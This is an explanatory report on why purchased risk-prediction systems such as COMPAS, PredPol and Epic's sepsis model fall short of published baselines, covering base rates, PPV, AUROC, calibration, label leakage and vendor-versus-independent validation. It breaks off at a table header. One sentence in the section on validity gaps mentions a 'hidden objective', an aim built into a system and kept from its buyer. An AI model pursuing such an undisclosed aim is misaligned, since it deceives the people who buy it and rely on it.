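# Why procured AI systems underperform published baselines in high-stakes public use

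## Baselines, accuracy measures and fair comparison

Courts, hospitals, child-protection agencies and benefit offices use software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, fall gravely ill, suffer abuse or claim money they are not owed. Staff consult the estimate when they decide whom to detain, treat, visit or investigate. A *procured system* is a predictive or generative system that a public body or hospital buys or licenses from an outside supplier. Its *baseline* is the simpler or existing method it has to beat, which may be a short formula, a paper checklist, current practice or a published result.

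Some procured systems have done no better than their baselines, and a few have done worse. Establishing this in a given case takes care, because a supplier, a university team and an agency can each measure "accuracy" honestly and get three different numbers.

### How public bodies buy predictive systems

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities acquire AI. Five of the cities had no capacity to build such systems. In the formal process, a city publishes a request for proposals describing what it needs, and vendors submit written proposals. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, compared their scores, and picked three vendors to give live demonstrations before moving to the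 contract.

Nobody in this sequence has to run the system on the city's own records. Often nobody could, because cities had to sign a contract before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall. Technical reviewers looked at security, usability and fit with existing software, but did not usually check whether the system predicts what it is supposed to. That approach suits ordinary software, which staff can assume is programmed correctly, but it is a poor way to review a statistical model, which can run without a fault and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

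Many acquisitions follow a shorter process. Employees can buy cheap tools on a purchasing card if the price is below a set limit, adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, or accept software for free. In hospitals, predictive models often come from the company that already supplies the electronic health record. The nineteen interviews were arranged through personal contacts and weighted towards large cities, so they cannot establish how common each route is, but they show how a system can reach the public without the buyer having measured its accuracy.

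### Flags, false alarms and base rates

A typical system gives each person a score, and staff act on everyone whose score passes a cut-off, the *decision threshold*. The system flags those people. Four quantities describe how the flags turn out:

- The *base rate* is the share of true cases in the population that the system scores.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags.
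- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV), also known as precision, is the share of flagged people who turn out to be true cases.

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags, and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In this invented example, an office scores 10,000 people with a system that has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The two columns differ only in how common the outcome is.

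| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| True cases flagged (60%) | 120 | 12 |
| Non-cases | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| Non-cases flagged (5%) | 490 | 499 |
| All flags | 610 | 511 |
| PPV | 19.7% | 2.3% |

About one flag in five is correct at a base rate of 2%, but only about one in 43 at 0.2%. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone is a non-case at both rates, while the number of true cases falls tenfold.

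Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the relation into a formula that works for any system with a yes-or-no flag. The likelihood ratio (LR) is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. With *b* for the base rate:

PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (1 / LR))

For at least half the flags to be right, the positive likelihood ratio (LR) must be at least (1 − *b*) / *b*, where *b* is the base rate. That is 49 at a base rate of 2% and 499 at 0.2%. The invented system's LR is 12. To reach 49 with the same 60% sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 98.8%.

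Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 people whom the system classifies correctly, hides the problem. The system scores 94.3% in the first column, while a rule that flags nobody would score 98%.

A system with a low PPV can still be worth using. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Clinicians often recommend a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets one. By that standard, a PPV of 20%, or one correct flag in five, is quite good. Whether a PPV is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag, because an unnecessary phone call does less harm than an unnecessary night in jail.

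### What AUROC does and does not measure

Validation studies of pretrial risk tools typically report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or often just AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. According to Pollanen, these studies rarely report positive predictive value (PPV) at the thresholds that courts use.

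If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, a system with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an AUROC of about 0.91. That would look impressive in a sales document, but it is the same in both columns of the table, including the one with 12 hits and 499 false alarms. AUROC compares cases with non-cases one pair at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many non-cases there are. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated data. Copying every non-case 99 times cut the base rate from 50% to 1% but didn't change the curve. In a similar exercise in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 94% of the flags from a model with 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity were correct at a base rate of 50%, compared with 47% at a base rate of 5%. For a more ordinary AUROC of 0.70, Pollanen gives approximate PPVs of 70%, 25% and 10% at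 base rates of 50%, 10% and 3%.

Pollanen concludes that AUROC is misleading. Van Calster and colleagues, replying to other writers who made the same complaint, see no grounds for it, because AUROC properly measures ranking whether the outcome is rare or common. But they add that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds, since AUROC is a sound measure of ranking and misleads when people read it as a measure of how reliable a flag is.

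AUROC also does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every probability that ADNEX produces by 100. A woman almost certain to have cancer would then get a risk near 1%, but the AUROC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order. A supplier can usually correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this also preserves their order, so it cannot improve weak ranking or the trade-off between hits and false alarms.

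### Three gaps behind the word "underperformed"

A tool's reported accuracy can depend on whether its vendor or an independent group measured it. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies of violence risk tools co-written by the tools' designers with independent studies, drawing on research from 1966 to 2011. Predictive validity was two times higher in the designers' own studies, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on one such tool. Expertise is a possible reason, as well as dishonesty. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a 2025 review, notes that designers' involvement often reflects special expertise with their instrument, which ordinary users may lack. In either case, a buyer may get less accurate predictions than the designers reported. Some tools have no independent results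 to compare with the designers' figures. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a 2022 review, found that only the developers of two tools, ORAS and OASys, had validated them.

The usual remedy is *external validation*, which tests a model on data from places or periods that its developers did not use to build it. Ideally, people independent of the developers run the test. Internal validation uses held-back data from the same population as the development data, so it cannot reveal that a model fails elsewhere.

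A vendor's accuracy figure can hold up under all these checks, and the purchase can still be a waste if a formula with two inputs does equally well. Evaluators can find this out only by comparing the system with that simple baseline.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the gap between test results and performance in use to the records available to developers. Courts learn about re-arrest before trial only for defendants whom a judge released, and lenders learn about default only for applicants whose loans they approved. A test on such records covers only the people whom earlier decision-makers released or approved, while the system in use will score all defendants or applicants.

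A model may also predict a *proxy target*, which is a recorded outcome used in place of the one the public body cares about, such as arrest in place of crime or medical spending in place of illness. A model can predict its proxy very well but still serve its purpose poorly. A *hidden objective*, by contrast, is an aim built into a system but not disclosed to its buyer or users, and good accuracy figures do not rule one out.

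A *silent run*, in which the system scores live cases but nobody sees or acts on the scores, narrows this last gap. It tests whether the predictions remain accurate on current cases and data feeds. It can't test whether the scores would improve staff decisions, because staff don't see them.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison tests a system and its baseline on the same people. One study of autism prediction left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated how well its model would do in a clinic. A purchased model that has to score borderline cases as well will look worse than that baseline, even if it is just as good.

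Both methods must also predict the same outcome. By Pollanen's figures, re-arrest for any offense occurs in 20–30% of US pretrial cases, and re-arrest for a violent felony in 2–5%. Many published evaluations use re-arrest for any offense, so a judge can learn little from their positive predictive values about how often a flag for violence is correct.

When a model makes its prediction matters as much, and is easier to get wrong. *Label leakage* is the use of information that exists only because someone already suspected or acted on the outcome, and it inflates measured accuracy. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis model that learns from the antibiotics doctors have started for sepsis. Comparing that model with a checklist filled in on arrival is unfair, because the antibiotic data reflect the doctor's conclusion and the checklist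 was completed before the doctor reached it.

Finally, both methods should be compared at the same number of flags. In the office from the table, with a base rate of 2%, a checklist that flags 300 people and catches 75 of the 200 true cases would have a higher PPV than the system (25% against 19.7%) but a lower sensitivity (37.5% against 60%). If the checklist is loosened until it also flags 610 people, whichever method catches more true cases is better on both measures. If the checklist can't be adjusted that finely, the system can be tightened to 300 flags instead. Caseworkers can only visit so many families in a week, so the office usually works with a fixed number of flags anyway.

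### When the published baseline is inflated

The published baseline may itself be inflated. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and every review found data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage is broader than label leakage and includes failing to separate the data for building a model from the data for testing it, using inputs that no real user would legitimately have (such as drugs for high blood pressure as a predictor of high blood pressure), and testing on data that do not represent the population the claim is about.

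One case study examined civil war prediction, where complex machine-learning models had seemed to perform far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is decades old. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information from the test set into the model. Two other papers reused that dataset, and a fourth used proxies for the outcome as predictors. With these errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

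By May 2024 the two authors' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown from its 2023 total to 41 reviews, covering 30 fields and 648 papers. One review, of work in law, found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. These totals are not an error rate for machine learning as a whole, because they come from reviews that reported problems rather than from a random sample of papers.

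*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often medical prediction models use information that would not be available when the prediction is made. It reviewed 100 studies, taken in order of citations per year, that had built prediction models on MIMIC, a public database of hospital records from Boston. Ninety-two predicted something that would happen during the same hospital stay, and 37 of those (40.2%) used that stay's billing codes as inputs. Staff finalise these codes only after discharge, and the database's documentation warns against using them this way. When Ramadan and colleagues trained models on the codes alone to predict death in hospital, the AUROC was about 0.97. The most predictive codes included brain death and an encounter for palliative care.

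How much leakage inflates a score depends on which variables leak. *LeakBench* (2026) uses figures from Bao and colleagues in which leaked variables raised a precision-based score for predicting hospital death from 0.242 to 0.444. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that measurements that merely correlate with the diagnostic criteria raised accuracy by up to five percentage points. When the models used measurements that form part of the definition of the disease, they all reached between 98.75% and 100%, regardless of their earlier accuracy.

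A hospital whose purchased model has an AUROC of, say, 0.85, against a published 0.97, may have bought a weak product, but the published figure may equally be inflated or come from different patients. The hospital could find out whether the product is weak by running both models on the same records, with only the information that staff had at the time. If the published model stays near 0.97, the product is weak. If it also drops to 0.85, the baseline was inflated or does not carry over to this hospital. Reading the papers more carefully is no substitute for this test. None of the errors in the civil-war studies were visible in the articles, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them by going through the code and data.

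## Criminal justice: COMPAS reoffending scores and Plainfield's crime forecasts

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, a US company that trades as equivant, owns and sells it. The tool dates from the 1990s and is based on an older instrument, the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised). According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask defendants 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model then scores the risk of any new offence from 1 to 10, and another scores the risk of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

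Courts and parole boards consult reoffending scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper, judges and parole boards have relied on these scores increasingly over the past decade, and a high score can keep a defendant from getting a lighter sentence or early release. The score does not decide the case by itself, and few people recommend following it blindly.

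### A two-input formula against COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with two baselines, untrained volunteers and a very short formula. They used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 and whether police arrested them again within two years. The news organisation ProPublica had investigated these scores in 2016 and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label.

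Dressel and Farid selected 1,000 defendants at random and wrote a short description of each, giving age, sex, current charge and prior record. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, so about 20 people judged each defendant. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right. They earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% correct.

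The average volunteer correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62% of the time. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the volunteers' combined answers were 67% accurate and COMPAS was 65.2% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since 48% of these defendants reoffended, predicting that no one would reoffend would have been 52% accurate. A second group of volunteers, who also saw each defendant's race, reached 66.5%.

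However, the crowd and COMPAS made the same prediction about reoffending for only 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants in the sample, and opposite predictions for the other 308. Based on the published percentages, the crowd was right about roughly 163 of those 308 and COMPAS about roughly 145. The label therefore depended on the choice of method for nearly a third of defendants, and neither method was clearly better.

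The formula is the more useful baseline for a court, because a court is unlikely to poll 20 people on every case. It was a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and predicts reoffending if the total passes a cut-off. With seven inputs, it was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. With only age and number of prior convictions, its accuracy was nearly the same, at about 67%.

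A year earlier, a group led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had produced a list of rules based on age, sex and prior convictions. The list could fit on a business card and predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

### Replies from the vendor and from other researchers

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the vendor, equivant, objected mainly to the figure of 137 inputs. It said that the COMPAS risk score uses only six, and that the great majority of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs, such as treatment. If so, Dressel and Farid exaggerated how much more complex COMPAS is than their two-input model. Their result would still hold, because the COMPAS score did no better than that model. Outsiders cannot easily check the number of inputs because COMPAS is proprietary.

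The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their formula on the same records, which would have inflated its accuracy. A later replication largely answers this objection. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, fitted a simple statistical model to 6,214 of the Broward defendants and tested it on the other 1,000. The model was right 68% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The objection still holds in part, because both sets of records came from one county, which gave the model an advantage over a ready-made product. A county with its own records could gain the same advantage at little cost.

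Finally, equivant welcomed the near-tie between COMPAS and the formula as confirmation that COMPAS works, and said an AUROC of 0.70 was increasingly accepted as the standard for such tools. The finding supports the claim that COMPAS predicts better than chance, but it gives a buyer no reason to choose COMPAS over the formula.

The comparison with volunteers drew heavier criticism. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues stressed that they had no ties to COMPAS or its owner, though several had spent their careers developing and studying risk assessments. They argued that the experiment had coached the volunteers by giving them descriptions that contained almost nothing except known predictors of reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick those out from statements by lawyers and victims, family history and much else. Judges also rarely learn whether their predictions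 were right. COMPAS also beat the volunteers, taken individually, by a small but statistically significant margin.

Lin and colleagues tested two of these objections, that participants received feedback and that the case descriptions were thin, with 645 participants and four sets of cases. In the original Broward set, participants scored 64% with feedback and 62% without it. In the other three sets, where reoffending was less common, the algorithms were more accurate than the participants. For re-arrest for a violent crime in Broward, which had a base rate of 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because those without feedback predicted re-arrest too often even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

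A rule that predicts no violent re-arrest for anyone is also right 89% of the time, so the volunteers scored lower because they raised false alarms, not because COMPAS had identified the dangerous defendants. Ranking defendants by risk is a better test here, and the percentages correct in the original study did not measure it. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods*, a published comment on that study, likewise objects that the study and the press coverage overlooked other measures of performance. Lin and colleagues found that individual volunteers without feedback ranked defendants less accurately than COMPAS on both Broward outcomes.

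Algorithms outperformed people most clearly on two sets of cases scored with the LSI-R, the instrument from which COMPAS descends. Some volunteers judging these cases saw ten additional risk factors, such as employment and drinking problems. The researchers then measured the share of all reoffenders who were in the half of the cases ranked as riskiest. Random ranking would give 50%.

| Ranking method, with the additional factors | Base rate 29% | Base rate 9% |
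|---|---|---|
| Volunteers without feedback | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| Researchers' own simple model | 66% | 80% |

The volunteers gained little from the additional information, and both statistical methods beat them. This is good evidence against replacing risk tools with unaided judgment. The bottom row is as relevant to a purchaser as the top one, because a standard regression on the same information did better than the established instrument in both sets. The regression also had a local advantage, since the researchers tested it on each case after fitting it to the other local cases.

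One defence of these products is that they do more than predict reoffending. Holsinger and colleagues point out that a full assessment also identifies problems that can change, such as addiction or unemployment, and cite studies in which treating them reduced reoffending. A formula based on age and prior convictions doesn't identify these problems, so an agency might reasonably buy COMPAS for its needs questionnaire. It would then have to judge the purchase by whether people get better help.

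### Faults in the Broward records

Much of this argument rests on one county's data, which has several weaknesses. It uses new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. People who commit crimes without being caught count as successes, and people whom the police watch more closely are more likely to count as failures. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's example that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A model can therefore score well partly by predicting where the police will look. Both methods share this flaw because they were tested against the same arrests. It therefore weakens the claim that either method correctly predicts the future conduct of two-thirds of defendants more than it weakens the finding that the two methods tied.

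The file also contains little beyond age, sex, charges and criminal history, which limits what an outside researcher can build from it and makes it poorly suited to testing whether richer information improves predictions. Its 48% base rate means the two outcomes are almost evenly balanced, which suits a measure like percentage correct but differs from most decisions a court faces. At the county's 11% base rate for violent re-arrest, Pollanen's figures imply that a tool meeting the standard equivant cites would be wrong about roughly three in four of the people it flagged.

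### Whether reoffending has a predictability ceiling

According to Route Fifty, Farid explains the tie by saying "there's no signal" left for a cleverer algorithm to find. He and Dressel also tried more complicated models, but none predicted better than age and prior convictions. Young people with long records reoffend more often. Beyond that, whether someone reoffends may depend on things that have not happened yet, such as a job, a relationship or a chance meeting. Attempts to predict life outcomes in struggling families have met similar limits.

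A commercial product, a crowd, a card of rules and several statistical models all reached about the same accuracy on the same records. They used nearly the same information, so the result shows only a limit on how accurate predictions from that information can be. Lin and colleagues' work with the LSI-R suggests that more information can raise the limit, because their simple model ranked people better once it had the ten additional factors. Even then, when the model was used to pick out the riskiest half of a group with a 9% base rate, it missed a fifth of those who went on to reoffend.

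The practical consequence for a public body is the same whether human behaviour or the records limit accuracy. If raising accuracy requires better information, a more elaborate formula applied to the same information isn't worth paying for. The vendor's statement that its score uses six inputs strengthens this point.

### The founders' trial of PredPol

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, forecast where crimes would happen rather than who would commit them. Police departments paid for daily maps marked with boxes about 500 feet (150 metres) square, where officers should spend their spare time on shift. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) described the method and reported trials of it in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two who had founded the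 company, and the other two worked for the police forces that hosted the trials.

The method borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one shock raises the chance of others nearby. For each box *n* at time *t*, it estimates a rate of crime:

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

The term μₙ is the box's steady long-run rate, which the software estimated from the past 365 days. Each earlier crime in the box, at time *tᵢ*, temporarily raises the rate above μₙ. On average a crime triggers θ further crimes, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The software re-estimated these quantities every morning, ranked all the boxes and put the top 20 on the map for each shift.

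To measure accuracy, the researchers had the software and a police crime analyst each choose 20 boxes per 12-hour shift. They scored a method only on days when officers did not have its map, which amounts to a silent run. They also worked out how well an automatic map of the past seven days' crimes would have done. Each figure below is the percentage of relevant crimes that fell inside a method's boxes.

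| | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol method | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Crime analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Seven-day crime map | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The method outperformed every baseline in all three places, predicting 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. The comparison is fairer than most that vendors offer, because it used working analysts and equal numbers of boxes. Its weakness is that the table omits an obvious simple baseline, a map of long-term hot spots made by counting the past *year's* crimes in each box. The PredPol method learned from a full year of crimes, and 62% of its boxes in Los Angeles were still in the same place 30 days later, so it behaved largely like such a map. Mohler and colleagues do cite other studies in which statistical models beat maps of long-term hot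 spots.

The trial also tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. For a total of 510 days, officers in three Los Angeles divisions received either the software's map or an analyst's, chosen at random each day. They did not know there were two kinds of map. On days with the software's map, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol inside the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. The analysts' maps showed no statistically significant effect.

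The published estimates do not establish that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did. They are 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes for the software and 0.47 for the analysts, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.51. The difference of 0.51 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be chance. The *amount* of patrol also wasn't randomised. Officers visited boxes when they had time to spare, and they have less spare time on days with many crimes. This would produce some of the link between more patrol and less crime even if patrols deterred nobody.

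Even if the 7.4% figure is accurate, it is far below what PredPol advertised. Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, quote the company's marketing claims of a 50% drop in residential burglaries and a 21% drop in violent crime compared with the same period a year earlier. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it cannot separate the software's effect from other changes.

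### What the forecasts did in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of crime-forecasting software and agreed to pay $15,500 for a second. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the forecasts with the city's own crime reports from 25 February to 18 December 2018. Journalists had found the forecasts on an unsecured server and obtained the reports through a public records request.

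The software issued 80 forecasts a day, for a total of 23,760 across only about 360 locations. Each specified a type of crime, a box and a shift of just under 12 hours. The journalists excluded the 129 forecasts for boxes that an officer had visited, and counted a forecast as correct if a crime of that type occurred in the box during the shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged the boxes to 600 feet square, which favoured the software.

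Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 matched a reported crime, a success rate of 0.6%. The rate for the 10,141 burglary forecasts was 0.1%. Across all types, fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts were right.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the founders' trial because they measure something different. The trial reported the share of *crimes* that fell inside a box (sensitivity), while The Markup's headline figure is the share of *boxes* that contained a crime (PPV). The Markup also gives sensitivity, and on that measure Plainfield looks no worse than Los Angeles.

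| | Southwest Los Angeles trial | Plainfield |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes per day | 40 | 80 |
| Crimes of the forecast types per day | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| Share of crimes inside a matching box | 4.7% | 10% |
| Share of boxes with a matching crime | about 1% | under 0.5% |

The 1% for Los Angeles comes from 46 crimes that fell in about 4,680 boxes. Even the founders' successful trial sent officers to about 100 boxes without a crime for every one with a crime. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since the trial pooled three kinds of property crime while Plainfield's forecasts had to match the type of crime, and Plainfield's enlarged boxes covered 44% more ground. But the main reason for Plainfield's low success rate is that the city had only 336 crimes of the forecast types in the whole period. If every one had fallen inside exactly one matching box, the success rate would still have been only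 1.4%.

### Deterrence, chance and the missing hot-spot map

Geolitica maintained that patrols prevent the crimes it forecasts, which would make a good forecast look like a false alarm. The trial offers some support for this, since the share of crimes inside the software's boxes in Southwest Los Angeles fell from 4.7% to 3.9% once officers had the map. But prevention cannot explain the Plainfield figures, because officers there visited about one forecast box in 200, and the department said even those visits were coincidences. Plainfield's use of the software was therefore close to a ten-month silent run, in which forecasts are recorded but not acted on.

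Unreported crime lowers the figures somewhat. According to a 2019 government report that The Markup cites, only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. Even if unreported robberies and assaults had fallen inside a box at the same rate as reported ones, the 0.6% would rise only to about 1.4%.

The Markup judged the forecasts only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. A rough calculation suggests the software did better than that for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the enlarged boxes for those crimes covered at most 2% of it at any moment. Randomly placed boxes would have matched about three of the 139 reported robberies and assaults, while the software's boxes matched 20. For burglary, random boxes would have matched about four of 116 and the software's matched eight, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

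Forecasting crime better than random guessing is easy because crime clusters. In one Seattle study, half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks, and any officer who knows the area will avoid most places with little crime. Plainfield needed a comparison between the forecasts and a map of the previous year's robberies, using the same number of boxes. Neither the company, the city nor The Markup published one. The evidence therefore shows that the forecasts were of little practical use in Plainfield, but not that they were less accurate than a free alternative.

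An independent test in England came closer to that comparison. Bryant and colleagues evaluated three commercial forecasting products and a model built by analysts at London's Metropolitan Police. The police model gave recent and nearby crimes more weight, in steps of 3, 2 and 1, and added up the weights in each grid square. All four forecast crime in Reading and Slough for 12 weeks in 2015, and each could mark about the same total area on the map.

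The products correctly forecast between 8.7% and 17.7% of crimes in Reading and between 4.0% and 10.1% in Slough. In Reading, only the difference between the best and worst products was statistically significant. The suppliers took part on condition of anonymity, so readers cannot tell from the published results where the home-made model ranked or whether PredPol took part. Many of the correct forecasts would not have surprised a local officer. For one product, a large share of the correctly forecast thefts from people in Reading happened in and around a single shopping centre.

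Police in the United States made the same complaint. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a thesis by Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, whose officers believed they could already make similar predictions from experience. When the department raised its concerns, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime. This was a serious limitation for a product sold to cities like Plainfield, which had about one relevant crime a day, compared with several times as many in the divisions used for the founders' trial.

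### What became of the product

Plainfield dropped the software. Captain David Guarino of its police department told The Markup that officers had rarely, if ever, used it, and that the money could have gone to a summer mentoring programme for children. The company's website carried a testimonial from a former Plainfield sergeant about a robbery ten feet from a forecast location, but Guarino did not recognise the incident. The Markup asked the 37 other departments in its earlier investigation to name an arrest that had come directly from a forecast, and none could.

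By October 2023, Geolitica was preparing to close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, the police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers, was acquiring some of its intellectual property and was moving its customers to Resource Router, a patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. It had already bought HunchLab, another crime-forecasting company, in 2018.

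## Hospital alerts: Epic's sepsis and deterioration models

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, but no single test confirms the condition. Software that warns staff before they suspect sepsis could therefore save lives, but a warning that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics helps little.

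The best-known product of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, whose electronic health record runs in 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. That version is a logistic regression whose inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication. The software usually calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes, and a score at or above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert.

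### Version 1 on the wards

Epic gave version 1 an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's own hospital reported 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They had tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which (6.6%) involved sepsis. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so it caught 843:

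- Sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%
- PPV = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The other 6,128 alerts were false alarms, affecting 17% of the patients without sepsis. That makes the likelihood ratio about 1.9, and it would have to be 14 for half the alerts to be right at this base rate.

Alerts on 6,971 stays chosen at random would have caught about 460 cases, so the model beat chance. But the baseline that matters to a hospital is its own staff's performance. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, so alerts might have helped one patient for every 38 issued.

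Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to differences in how the two groups defined sepsis and its timing, and did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, a proxy for sepsis itself, which clinicians sometimes miss.

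Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Michigan used a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed more. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

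The model had performed better in an earlier test, at least on accuracy. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the points-based warning score that five Colorado hospitals were already using. The model had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the score, and a PPV of 44%, against 33%. However, it reached its threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. One of the researchers worked for Epic, and the team identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had.

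Alerts also came late in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 visits from 2023. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, they found that version 1 had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had started, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

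### How one model can score 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for the cause of this pattern. They tested version 1 against three deadlines, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay they used the highest score the model had produced before the deadline. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, leaving out anything a doctor had ordered.

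| Deadline for the scores | Epic AUROC | Epic sensitivity | Epic PPV | Plain model AUROC |
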